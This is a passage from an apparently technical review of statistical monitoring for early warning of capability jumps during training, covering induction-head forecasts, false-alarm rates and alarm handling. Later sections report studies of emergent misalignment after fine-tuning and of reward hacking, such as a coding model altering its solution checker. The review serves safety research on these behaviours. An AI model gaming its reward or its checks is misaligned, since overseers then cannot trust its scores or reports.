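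Kakati tried two baselines. The first used the run's own readings from epochs 30 to 60, much like a self-starting chart whose baseline stops updating. Seven of the 26 declines began in that period, so in those cases the baseline already included the change. The second compared the run with four control runs that had not declined, as in batch monitoring. It subtracted their typical change at the same epoch and divided the result by their usual variation.

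The charts performed poorly with either baseline. Even the best combinations of signal and chart, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs before or after the start of a decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and some of those alarms may have come after the decline began. One of the best signals also raised alarms in six or seven of the 13 runs without a decline, and another did so in two. For one weaker signal, using the control runs as the baseline greatly reduced false alarms without losing many correct ones.

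The same charts worked very well on a different signal, which measured how the encoder responded when Kakati changed the shape in a picture but kept its energy fixed. With the control-run baseline, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. Measuring this signal requires knowing how the pictures were made. The label-free signals mostly kept improving while the encoder got worse, so a better chart could not have made them much more useful.

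### Finding a change after the run has ended

Many studies that apply change-point methods to training look for where a complete record changed. This is easier than monitoring a run, which requires deciding at each reading whether to raise an alarm, without seeing later readings. Xie and colleagues call the first task offline detection and the second sequential detection.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (March 2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor located changes in 67 grammatical categories. They trained a language model on 100 million words and saved checkpoints up to step 30,800. For each category, they tracked whether grammatical sentences were more predictable to the model than ungrammatical ones. This measures the model's behaviour, not its internals.

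They call one of their methods CUSUM, but it is not Page's chart. For each possible split of the finished run, it calculates

|average after the split − average before the split|

and picks the split with the largest difference. At step 8,200, nobody could have calculated the average over the remaining 22,600 steps.

The method also has trouble with gradual change. If a signal rises in a straight line across checkpoints, the difference between the averages before and after a split is the same at every split, so noise determines which split the method picks. Noise is greatest near the ends, where one of the two averages contains only a few checkpoints. This may explain why the method placed the change at step 350, the second checkpoint, in about a quarter of the categories, and at step 28,000 or later in eight others.

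Their second method, from a software library called ruptures, looks for the point where the distribution of values changes most. It placed every change between steps 3,450 and 9,750. The two methods disagreed widely on some categories. For causative verbs, such as "break" in "break the glass", the first method placed the change at step 30,000 and ruptures placed it at step 8,200. For the nine categories that the model got right only late in training, the average was step 20,367 with the first method and step 6,994 with ruptures. A developer measuring how early a signal changes would therefore get very different answers from the two methods.

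Even correctly locating a change afterwards does not show that an alarm would have come in time. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information becomes available from one layer of a network to the next. In Pythia-410M, a retrospective method found a change at training step 256, before induction heads formed. The next public checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so a monitor that needed two more readings to confirm the change would have raised its alarm at step 1,000. By then, Pythia models could already continue repeated text, according to Howe's measurements.

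Retrospective methods are still useful for building a monitor because they can estimate when signals changed in past runs. A developer needs those change times to measure a sequential chart's detection delay on the same runs.

### How often to measure

In Howe's main experiment, the median gap between a precursor crossing its threshold and the skill appearing was 975 steps. Suppose a chart needs 10 observations to detect the change, about what a standard CUSUM needs for a one-sigma shift. The lead time then depends on the spacing of the measurements:

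| Steps between measurements | Detection delay in steps | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 875 |
| 25 | 250 | 725 |
| 50 | 500 | 475 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −25 |

Measuring every 25 steps gives 725 steps of warning, but measuring every 100 steps gives none, because the alarm comes 25 steps after the skill appears. Most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the first measurement after the change could already be too late.

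These figures assume independent readings. If readings 25 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5, each carries a third as much information about a lasting shift as an independent reading would. The delay then grows to about 30 readings, or 750 steps, and the lead time falls to 225 steps. However, *Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation*, a study of CUSUM charts, found that shorter intervals combined with a higher threshold can make false alarms considerably rarer without losing valid ones, even when readings are moderately correlated.

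The resources needed for measurement depend mainly on whether the developer has to save the model each time. Manna and colleagues considered it prohibitive to save even their small model at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 140 gigabytes. Saving a copy every 25 steps of a 143,000-step run would take about 800 terabytes.

Computing the signal while the model is already in memory avoids most of this. Karlov and Kravatskiy point out that recording the weight norm adds only one number per logged step. Computing a prefix-matching score for induction heads on 100 test sequences of 100 tokens takes about 0.16% of the computation of one Pythia training step, which processes about two million tokens and also computes the updates. Doing this every 25 steps would add less than 0.01% to the run's total computation.

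Searching for unknown features takes far more computation. Running the 400 million tokens that Bayazit and colleagues used for each crosscoder through one checkpoint takes about as much computation as 64 Pythia training steps, not counting the training of the crosscoder. Repeating this every 1,000 steps would add at least 6% to the run's computation, and repeating it every 25 steps would take more computation than training the model.

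A developer could chart a signal that takes little compute to measure every 25 steps and keep only the most recent checkpoints for closer study. For the 70-billion-parameter model, copies of the weights from the last 1,000 steps would take 5.6 terabytes. If the chart raised an alarm, researchers could run the more compute-intensive analysis on the checkpoints from before and after the change.

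## A scored test: forecasting induction heads with counted false alarms

Wang and colleagues counted the false alarms of a grokking detector, but none of the language-model studies described so far counted theirs. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* scores lead time, forecast accuracy and false alarms together. The skill it forecasts is continuing repeated text, which needs induction heads, and the warning comes from the previous-token heads that supply them with information. Howe is the only author and ran everything on one consumer graphics card. The models were tiny and learned from artificial text, but this made it practical to train 118 of them, including 33 that could not acquire the skill.

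### Rules fixed in advance

Before training the models, Howe wrote down the definitions and the alarm limit in a public code repository that dates every entry, but no outside body held the record.

The event occurred when the copy advantage reached 2 nats in two measurements in a row. The copy advantage measures how much better a model predicts random tokens the second time they appear. At 2 nats, the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability as it would without the repetition. An earlier definition placed the event at half of each run's highest score. That failed on one of the Pythia models, where an outlier late in training raised the highest score and so moved the event. It also couldn't be used in a live run, because the highest score isn't known until the run ends.

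The alarm sounded when a head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention, on average, to the preceding token. This is a Shewhart chart with one fixed limit. The monitor has to watch every head because the circuit can form in different heads in different runs. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model three times from the same starting weights, changing only the data order and the way the model represents tokens. The three finished models had no induction head in common.

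An alarm after the event received no credit for lead time, and a jump without an alarm counted as a miss. When choosing alarm limits, Howe allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run and required at least five negative runs for each choice. With five negative runs, a single false alarm gives a rate of 20%, so the limit had to produce none. Howe set the minimum at five because an earlier monitor, tuned against a single negative run, had given a meaningless result.

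Some negative runs would acquire the skill with more training, while in others the network has learned something that keeps the skill from forming. For the language models, Howe made runs in which the skill could not appear, either by removing all repetition from the training text, so that copying was never rewarded, or by removing one of the network's two layers.

### Thirty runs with different seeds

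The first experiment used 45 models: 30 ordinary ones with two layers, 10 trained without repeated passages and 5 with a single layer. In the artificial language, each token depended mainly on the one before it, and some passages repeated at varying distances. The distances had to vary because a model could otherwise learn to copy from a fixed number of places back, a shortcut Howe found in an early version.

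The 30 ordinary models acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first in all of them, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the way to the event. Howe compared it with two other signals using the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of the alarms matches the order of the events exactly:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
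| Previous-token score above 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, partial improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

Howe chose the loss limit with hindsight, to make the loss perform as well as possible. The loss ranked the runs just as well, but only because it detected the jump as it happened, and in the worst case its alarm came 25 steps late. The original plan was to compare signals by rank correlation alone, which would have made this a tie. Howe reports that as a failed prediction and now requires a lead time next to every correlation.

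Simpler forecasts need no monitor. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives all 30 models the same date, because they share a batch size and a context size. A developer who had trained a few of these models could also forecast, before the next run began, that the skill would appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that window from 1,750 steps to about 300, but the developer already knew that the skill was coming. For a dangerous capability, it is more important to know whether it will appear at all, and only the negative runs provide evidence about that.

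In the ten models trained without repetition, the highest previous-token score was between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the limit of 0.10. The one-layer models triggered no alarms either. Previous-token heads did not form without repetition, because a model can predict this language from the current token alone. Howe had expected them to form anyway and cause false alarms.

### Forecast windows and blind tests

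An alarm is more useful if it comes with a date. Howe forecast the event at 975 steps after the alarm and used split conformal prediction to put a window around that forecast. The method works as follows:

1. Make the forecast for a set of past runs, here 15 of the 30.
2. Record how far off each forecast was.
3. Set the window wide enough to cover the required share of those errors, with a small correction for the size of the set.

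For 90% coverage with 15 runs, the correction requires the window to cover even the largest error. The resulting window ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

Fifteen runs are few for this purpose. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives how much the true coverage varies between calibration sets, and its result implies that with 15 runs coverage would fall below 90% about one time in five. The guarantee also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on planning radiotherapy, states this condition. A run with a different architecture or learning rate might not satisfy it.

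Howe therefore tested the windows on new settings, fixing the rule first and scoring it once. The last column below gives the lowest true coverage that is compatible with each result at 95% confidence:

| Test | What changed | Events inside the window | Lowest plausible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
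| Second blind test | New table of which tokens follow which | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| Third blind test | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 55% |

In the first two blind tests, the alarm preceded the event in all 20 runs, with median lead times of 1,012 and 988 steps. Howe had expected the fixed figure of 975 steps to be the weakest part of the rule, and had set the pass mark for the first test at 7 of 10. The second test is less demanding than Howe's description of "an entirely different language" suggests, because the same program generated both languages, with different random choices.

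### From a fixed gap to a fixed fraction

The third blind test used a different forecast, because assuming a fixed gap between the alarm and the event had failed by then. Howe halved and doubled the learning rate and the batch size to find out what sets the gap. Halving either one lengthened the gap by a factor of about 2.3. At half the learning rate, a gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, so the event would come more than 1,000 steps after the forecast window closed. If doubling the learning rate shortened the gap by the same factor, the event would come about 430 steps after the alarm, long before the window opened.

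The alarm did, however, come at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event. Across 80 runs from all the experiments so far, the median was 0.843, which gives the rule

event ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

This makes sense if changing the learning rate or batch size speeds up or slows down the whole process by a single factor. An alarm at step 5,500 predicts the event at about step 6,500, and an alarm at step 11,000 predicts it at about step 13,000.

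Howe found this pattern after the fact and so tested it on new runs, predicting that each event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. All five did, at 1.16 to 1.23 times. But the window is wide, because its limits come from the most extreme of the 80 earlier runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is more than four times as wide as the old window and not much narrower than the whole spread among the first 30 seeds. The new rule is useful mainly when the training settings have changed and the old dates no longer apply.

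The fraction ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, so 10% to 26% of the time to the event remained when the alarm sounded. Nobody knows why the figure is near 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that different structures compete for the same training signal, and that the induction circuit is delayed while the network is still learning other patterns. The fraction may differ for another skill or a larger network.

### A language built to cause false alarms

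The first negative runs were easy because the precursor, a previous-token head, had no other use in them. Howe then designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head helped with ordinary prediction whether or not the text contained repetition. Two earlier designs had failed. One language was impossible to learn, so there was no reason for the heads to form, and another had so much else to learn that induction heads did not appear in the time available.

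Howe trained ten blocked models on this trap language. The alarm sounded in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, so it was now useless as a sign of induction heads.

*What Survives the Reset* reports a similar case, though it was not designed as a trap. Fittschen and colleagues trained models with 127 million parameters on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually close but different kinds may cross. These models formed a few previous-token heads and no induction heads. When the researchers then trained them on English, one previous-token head reappeared in the same place in all three runs, yet induction heads formed no earlier than in models that started from scratch. The precursor is therefore not sufficient, but it is still necessary. In another of their models, which had learned English first, switching off both previous-token heads cut the strongest induction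 head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

Howe fixed this by requiring both a high previous-token score and a partial improvement in copying at the same measurement. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying also gave brief false alarms in two of the ten ordinary runs. Together they raised no alarm in the ten blocked runs. In the ten ordinary runs, they ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

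The combined alarm is not purely internal, because it goes off only after the model has begun to show slight signs of the skill in its behaviour. A developer would therefore need a graded behavioural test that registers the first small improvements, and for many dangerous capabilities the usual tests record only success or failure. Howe also tried an alarm that needs no behavioural test, based on the first rise in the induction score. It too raised no false alarms in the trap language, and it ranked the events almost as well (0.988), but its median lead time was only 550 steps.

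### What "certified" means with 33 negative runs

Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified" because the correctly chosen alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs. That is more than Xu's six control runs, but still a small sample. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out the limit for drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

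highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 9% for 33 runs and 26% for 10 runs. Howe would have needed 299 blocked runs without an alarm to bring it down to 1%.

It also matters which alarm Howe scored on which runs:

| Blocked runs | Number | False alarms, previous-token score alone | False alarms, combined alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition, first experiment | 10 | 0 | 0 |
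| One layer, first experiment | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First blind test | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second blind test | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third blind test | 2, judging by the total | 0 | 0 |
| Trap language | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The simple alarm, which produced the lead time of 975 steps and the blind test results, raised false alarms in 10 of 33 runs. The combined alarm raised none, but it can sound only if the previous-token score reaches its limit, which did not happen in 23 of the runs. Only the other ten, the trap runs, tested whether the behavioural condition can stop a false alarm, so 26% is the fairer upper bound on the combined alarm's false-alarm rate when the score does reach its limit.

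Even those ten runs were favourable to the combined alarm. Copying didn't help the models predict their training text, so the partial improvement in copying was unlikely to appear. In a harder negative run, a model would learn to copy a little and then stop improving. The simple alarm also had a perfect record before Howe built the trap language. In a different language, some other circuit might produce the same signal, so no number of runs in this one can limit the false-alarm rate there.

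### When the training recipe changes

The other half of Howe's study reuses 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. In many of them Howe had changed the training method, which shifted the time of generalisation by up to a factor of 100. Howe could therefore tune a monitor on ordinary runs and test it on altered ones.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, describes some of these changes. A network learned addition modulo 97 with an extra term in the loss, which pushed it to represent chosen groups of number pairs in similar ways. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, added a further grouping, by the approximate size of the two numbers. The groups decided whether the network generalised within 50,000 epochs:

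| Pairs that the extra term grouped together | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| Pairs with the same sum (the right answer) | 22 of 30 |
| Pairs with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Pairs of similar size | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference does no harm because the network can represent differences with the same waves it needs for sums. It cannot represent size or random groups with those waves.

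The first row also shows why a monitor based on the weight norm would fail. The extra term raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and most of the networks still generalised. When Howe forced ordinary networks through the same sequence of norms without the extra term, none of 15 generalised, so the same norms preceded opposite outcomes.

Howe measured the effect on warnings using the handwritten digits. A monitor that combined several signals gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms in the blocked runs. On runs with altered training methods, it stopped giving useful warnings, as did a monitor that used the weight norm alone. The combined monitor had avoided false alarms by learning to ignore apparent progress unless the norm was in its usual range. It failed because the altered methods moved the norm out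 of that range.

A simpler monitor that tracked only what the network's internal activity represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning on the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled real ones. Tuning a monitor to reduce false alarms may therefore make it less reliable on altered runs, while a simpler monitor may raise too many.

Howe got around this trade-off by taking the acceptable range of norms from the earlier experiments on how the norm affects grokking, rather than fitting it to the ordinary runs. Combined with the simple monitor, this range gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs, or 53% of the delay, and missed no jumps. This approach depends on knowing why the norm matters. Limits fitted to the arithmetic runs did not work on the digits, or vice versa.

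Two other results were negative. On the arithmetic runs, no monitor stayed within the 5% limit on false alarms, because blocked networks often showed more apparent progress than networks that did jump had shown beforehand. A signal that needed no labels, based on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new blocked runs when tested under rules fixed in advance. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than signs that the network was about to generalise.

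It is also less certain that blocking worked in the grokking runs than in the language models. One network with the size grouping generalised, and Howe reports that several others had reached substantial accuracy on new sums when training ended.

### Public checkpoints

The order of events also holds in models that other people trained. Howe examined five Pythia runs with up to 410 million parameters, and found the precursor in place one public checkpoint before the skill. These readings are typical:

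| Tokens of training | Previous-token score | Induction score | Copy advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 2.1 billion | Not reported | 0.93 | 9.7 |

The previous-token alarm came before the loss alarm in four of the five runs, even when the loss limit was chosen with hindsight. Howe then applied the same fixed rules to two generations of OLMo, which have different architectures and training data. At 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats, still short of the criterion. It met the criterion by 12 billion tokens. OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copy advantage at 1 billion tokens, and it met the criterion by 21 billion.

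These results support the order but give little evidence about the length of the warning. All five Pythia runs met the criterion at the same checkpoint, so they cannot show whether runs with earlier alarms also have earlier events. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) met the same obstacle and trained its own small model with more frequent checkpoints, because Pythia's were too far apart around the formation of induction heads.

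Another reason Howe gives is that public collections contain only one run per configuration. That overlooks the extra Pythia seeds from van der Wal and colleagues, but their checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, just where the skill appears. In Howe's small models, the slowest seed took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If Pythia's seeds vary by a similar amount, all ten runs of one size could easily acquire the skill between those two checkpoints, which are almost a factor of two apart. None of these public runs is a negative run, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

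One Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, later lost much of the skill, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. An alarm that can sound only once would have missed this drop.

### What is missing at frontier scale

Howe does not claim that the method would work on a frontier model, and lists several obstacles. The most basic is that, unlike induction heads, most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor. Howe's protocol can score a proposed precursor, but someone must first find one by studying how the capability works.

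The forecasts also came from 30 runs of one recipe, while a developer usually trains a frontier model once. Any change to the recipe that alters the pace of learning would require recalibration. Howe advises developers to measure their own ratio between alarm and event instead of using 1.19.

Howe considers a library of blocked runs the study's most practical lesson for developers. They would train models with the material for one skill removed, include some in which the precursor is useful for another purpose, and count how often the alarm sounds. Removing repetition from the text was enough to block copying, but blocking cyberattack skills would be much harder. If those skills grow out of general programming ability, as the AI Security Institute suspects, removing everything that teaches them would leave a model too different from the real one for a fair comparison.

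## From an alarm to a decision about a dangerous capability

Howe's forecasts relied on a known precursor, but nobody has found one for the ability to break into a computer network. A model has to map the network, find a weakness, write code that exploits it and recover when something fails. Each of these steps probably depends on many circuits that the model also uses for ordinary programming.

The closest results come from later stages of training. They cover malicious answers after fine-tuning and cheating on training tasks, which are more about what a model tends to do than what it can do.

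### Watching a trait grow during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It can change far more than the developer intended. For example, models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws have given malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Monitoring should be easier during fine-tuning than during the original training run. The model probably already represents malicious characters internally, because its training text contained many of them, so a monitor can track whether an existing feature grows stronger. The monitor can also use the model from before fine-tuning as a baseline.

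Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but describes one model at a time. This one had 2.1 million features.
2. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each subject.
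3. They measured every feature on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
4. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned copies. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. In some cases the feature revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did, and they propose using such features as an early-warning system.

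A developer who charts only this feature also avoids the longer detection delay of a wide search. By the formula for watching many charts, following all 2.1 million features would add about 29 readings to the delay for a one-sigma shift.

However, "in some cases" doesn't give a detection rate, and the researchers found the feature by comparing models they already knew were misaligned. A fair test would include harmless fine-tuning that might also raise the feature, such as fine-tuning on crime novels. This would serve the same purpose as Howe's trap language.

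A persona vector, a simpler version of the same idea, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Software can find this direction from a written description of the trait. A developer can then chart how far the model's average activity has moved in that direction since fine-tuning began. Barez and colleagues report that this movement correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. Before fine-tuning, the developer can also use the vector to identify training examples likely to produce the trait.

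Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Developers could use such a forecast to choose which questions to test most closely, but it doesn't predict when the model's answers will change.

A model's behaviour can also give early signs. *Emergent Misalignment* tested a model with about 7 billion parameters at every checkpoint of fine-tuning on medical and mathematical data. It describes hallucination, the invention of false information, as an early failure. In the medical runs, hallucination rose sharply early in training.

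### An internal transition that did not repeat

Earlier research had reported an abrupt change inside models as they became misaligned, which would be an ideal signal for a control chart. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. Throughout, they trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the model.

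Every five steps, the researchers measured the angle between the direction from the adapter's current parameters to those of five steps earlier and the direction to those of five steps later. The cosine of this angle is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. A live monitor would have to wait five steps to compute it.

A chart of this measure would have been of little use. The measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in the model's answers and did not recur in the later phases. In those phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

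The behaviour was also less stable than it first appeared. Forty examples of safe advice seemed enough to repair the model, and it stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. An alarm calibrated on the first version of the data would have reflected this accidental difference in length.

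This result comes from one model trained mainly on one kind of advice, and it does not refute the persona results, which used a different signal. But it shows why a warning signal needs testing on data other than the set that produced it.

### Signs of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding model might alter the program that checks its solutions.

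The usual charts do not show this. Developers commonly track the reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward keeps rising during reward hacking, because training optimises it, while the divergence can stay within its limit. Developers need a separate measurement of quality to see the decline.

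Other simple measurements can change before a problem appears. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer biomedical questions by searching for evidence, with a second model checking its answers. Under a strong checker, the reward levelled off around step 50, answers became very short around step 60, the model began to avoid searching around step 110, and it drifted into other languages around step 140. None of this happened with a weaker checking signal. A chart of answer length could have warned of the search problem about 50 steps ahead, but two configurations are too few to estimate reliably how often such an alarm would be false.

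In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from several measurements at once. The models were about the size of GPT-2, and the reward came from a network trained to imitate human preferences. Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while an outside language model judged the later answer less helpful.

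The predictor used only measurements from before each change, including the scores, answer length, repetition and the reward network's uncertainty. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, but reward hacking made up only 6.6% of the test cases. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Reward hacking followed | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 150 |
| No alarm | 8 | 388 |

The predictor caught 79% of the cases, but five out of six alarms were false. Abahana recommends it for choosing which answers to check first, not for certifying that a model is safe.

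Even this result may be optimistic, because the test cases came from the same prompts and training runs as the cases used to fit the predictor. A high judge score beforehand was the strongest predictor, and a low reward also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high or low scores often move back towards the average by chance, which may explain part of the predictor's success.

In 3 of the 12 training settings in Abahana's data, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. A monitor that charts only the average over all prompts would miss these cases.

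### Forecasts that use no internal signal

A developer can also forecast reward hacking before a run starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. It defined the hacking event as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

For each programming problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It ignores the network's parameters. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts, updates the probabilities according to rules learned from earlier runs, and repeats. After many simulated runs, it gives a range of likely dates for the event.

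Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast eight new training recipes for a model with 4 billion:

| Forecast based on | Typical error in the median date | Rank correlation between recipes |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 11% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 24% | 0.67 |

The simulator could predict the date of the event better than real runs could, because the date varied so much between runs that even the median of five runs was unreliable. It also found an order of training problems that delayed hacking by 97%. The starting rate of hacking predicted the date poorly, and some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the event.

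All of this required known loopholes, a detector for them and the same pool of problems, so the simulator could not have predicted a new kind of hack. Where the simulator does apply, an internal monitor would need an error below 11% to be worth using.

For new capabilities, the main rival to an internal signal is fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data moves the jump further. They describe performance with a flat line that turns upwards at a certain training loss:

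performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the jump, and E is the loss at which the jump begins. With D fine-tuning examples, E follows the formula

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data, fitted k, α and C, and then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result predicts when larger models will have the skill without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could make a successful forecast this far ahead:

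| Test | Compute at the jump, relative to the largest model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

On the same scale, Howe's alarm gives much less notice, about 1.19 times the compute. The tasks were different, but fine-tuning could warn earlier than waiting for a precursor.

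It is also less precise than the table suggests. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true loss, though most of their errors were much smaller. In a separate forecast that they could not check, they estimated that LLaMA 2 models would need to grow from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters to improve by 0.15 nats on difficult programming problems. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a model nearly three times as large.

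Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent. Carrying out a cyberattack is one such task. The method also requires training examples of the dangerous skill, and if it works, it produces a model that has the skill early, so a developer would need strict security for the forecasting experiment.

### What an alarm means when jumps are rare

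Suppose 2% of training runs contain a dangerous jump. A monitor catches 90% of the jumps and falsely flags 5% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs:

- 20 contain a jump, and the monitor flags 18 of them.
- 980 do not, and the monitor flags 49 of them.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, or about 27%. The share depends heavily on how common jumps are:

| Runs that contain a jump | Alarms that are correct |
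|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

For half of its alarms to be correct when 2% of runs contain a jump, the monitor could flag at most 1.8% of the runs without a jump. Showing that at 95% confidence would take 162 such runs with no false alarms, about five times as many as Howe trained.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. It raises the probability of a jump from 2% to 27%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. If a closer test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the alarm's, a positive result after an alarm raises the probability to 87%. A negative result lowers it to 3.7%, still above the original 2%.

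Independence between the two stages is a strong assumption. If ordinary programming skill sets off both the chart and the closer test, the second result adds very little evidence of a dangerous capability. Two-stage testing also misses more jumps, because each stage misses one in ten and the two together catch only 81%.

A response is worth its cost if

probability of a jump > cost of the response / harm it would prevent

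In an invented case where acting in time prevents harm worth 100 units, the developer could set these levels in advance:

| Response | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run closer tests | 1 | 1% |
| Tighten security around the model | 20 | 20% |
| Pause the run | 60 | 60% |

The first alarm would justify closer tests and tighter security, and a positive result from an independent test would justify a pause. Nobody can put exact figures on the costs and harms involved, but a rough ranking is enough to show that the first alarm need not trigger the most expensive response.

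### How factories and refineries handle alarms

Factories often pair a control chart with a written procedure called an out-of-control action plan. The plan lists the patterns that count as an alarm, the checks to make in order, and the action to take for each result. The operator therefore does not have to decide under pressure what an unusual point means.

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, also limit the number of alarms. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, which excludes messages that need no action. Under the standard, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. The British guide EEMUA 191 also recommends no more than one every ten minutes in normal operation.

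A training monitor could exceed its own limit at a much lower rate. Suppose a developer watches 1,000 independent charts every 25 steps of a 143,000-step run, and each gives a false alarm once every 10,000 readings on average. The run would produce about 570 false alarms, or one every four hours if it lasts 90 days. If the developer responded to each alarm with a cyber range test lasting 15 hours, the time GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to solve Zero Energy, about four tests would have to be running at all times.

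A plant's staff can also respond promptly to every alarm and still be measuring the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. The tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The overflow exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, but that rate mostly counts accidents such as falls and cuts and is a poor guide to whether a tower might overflow.

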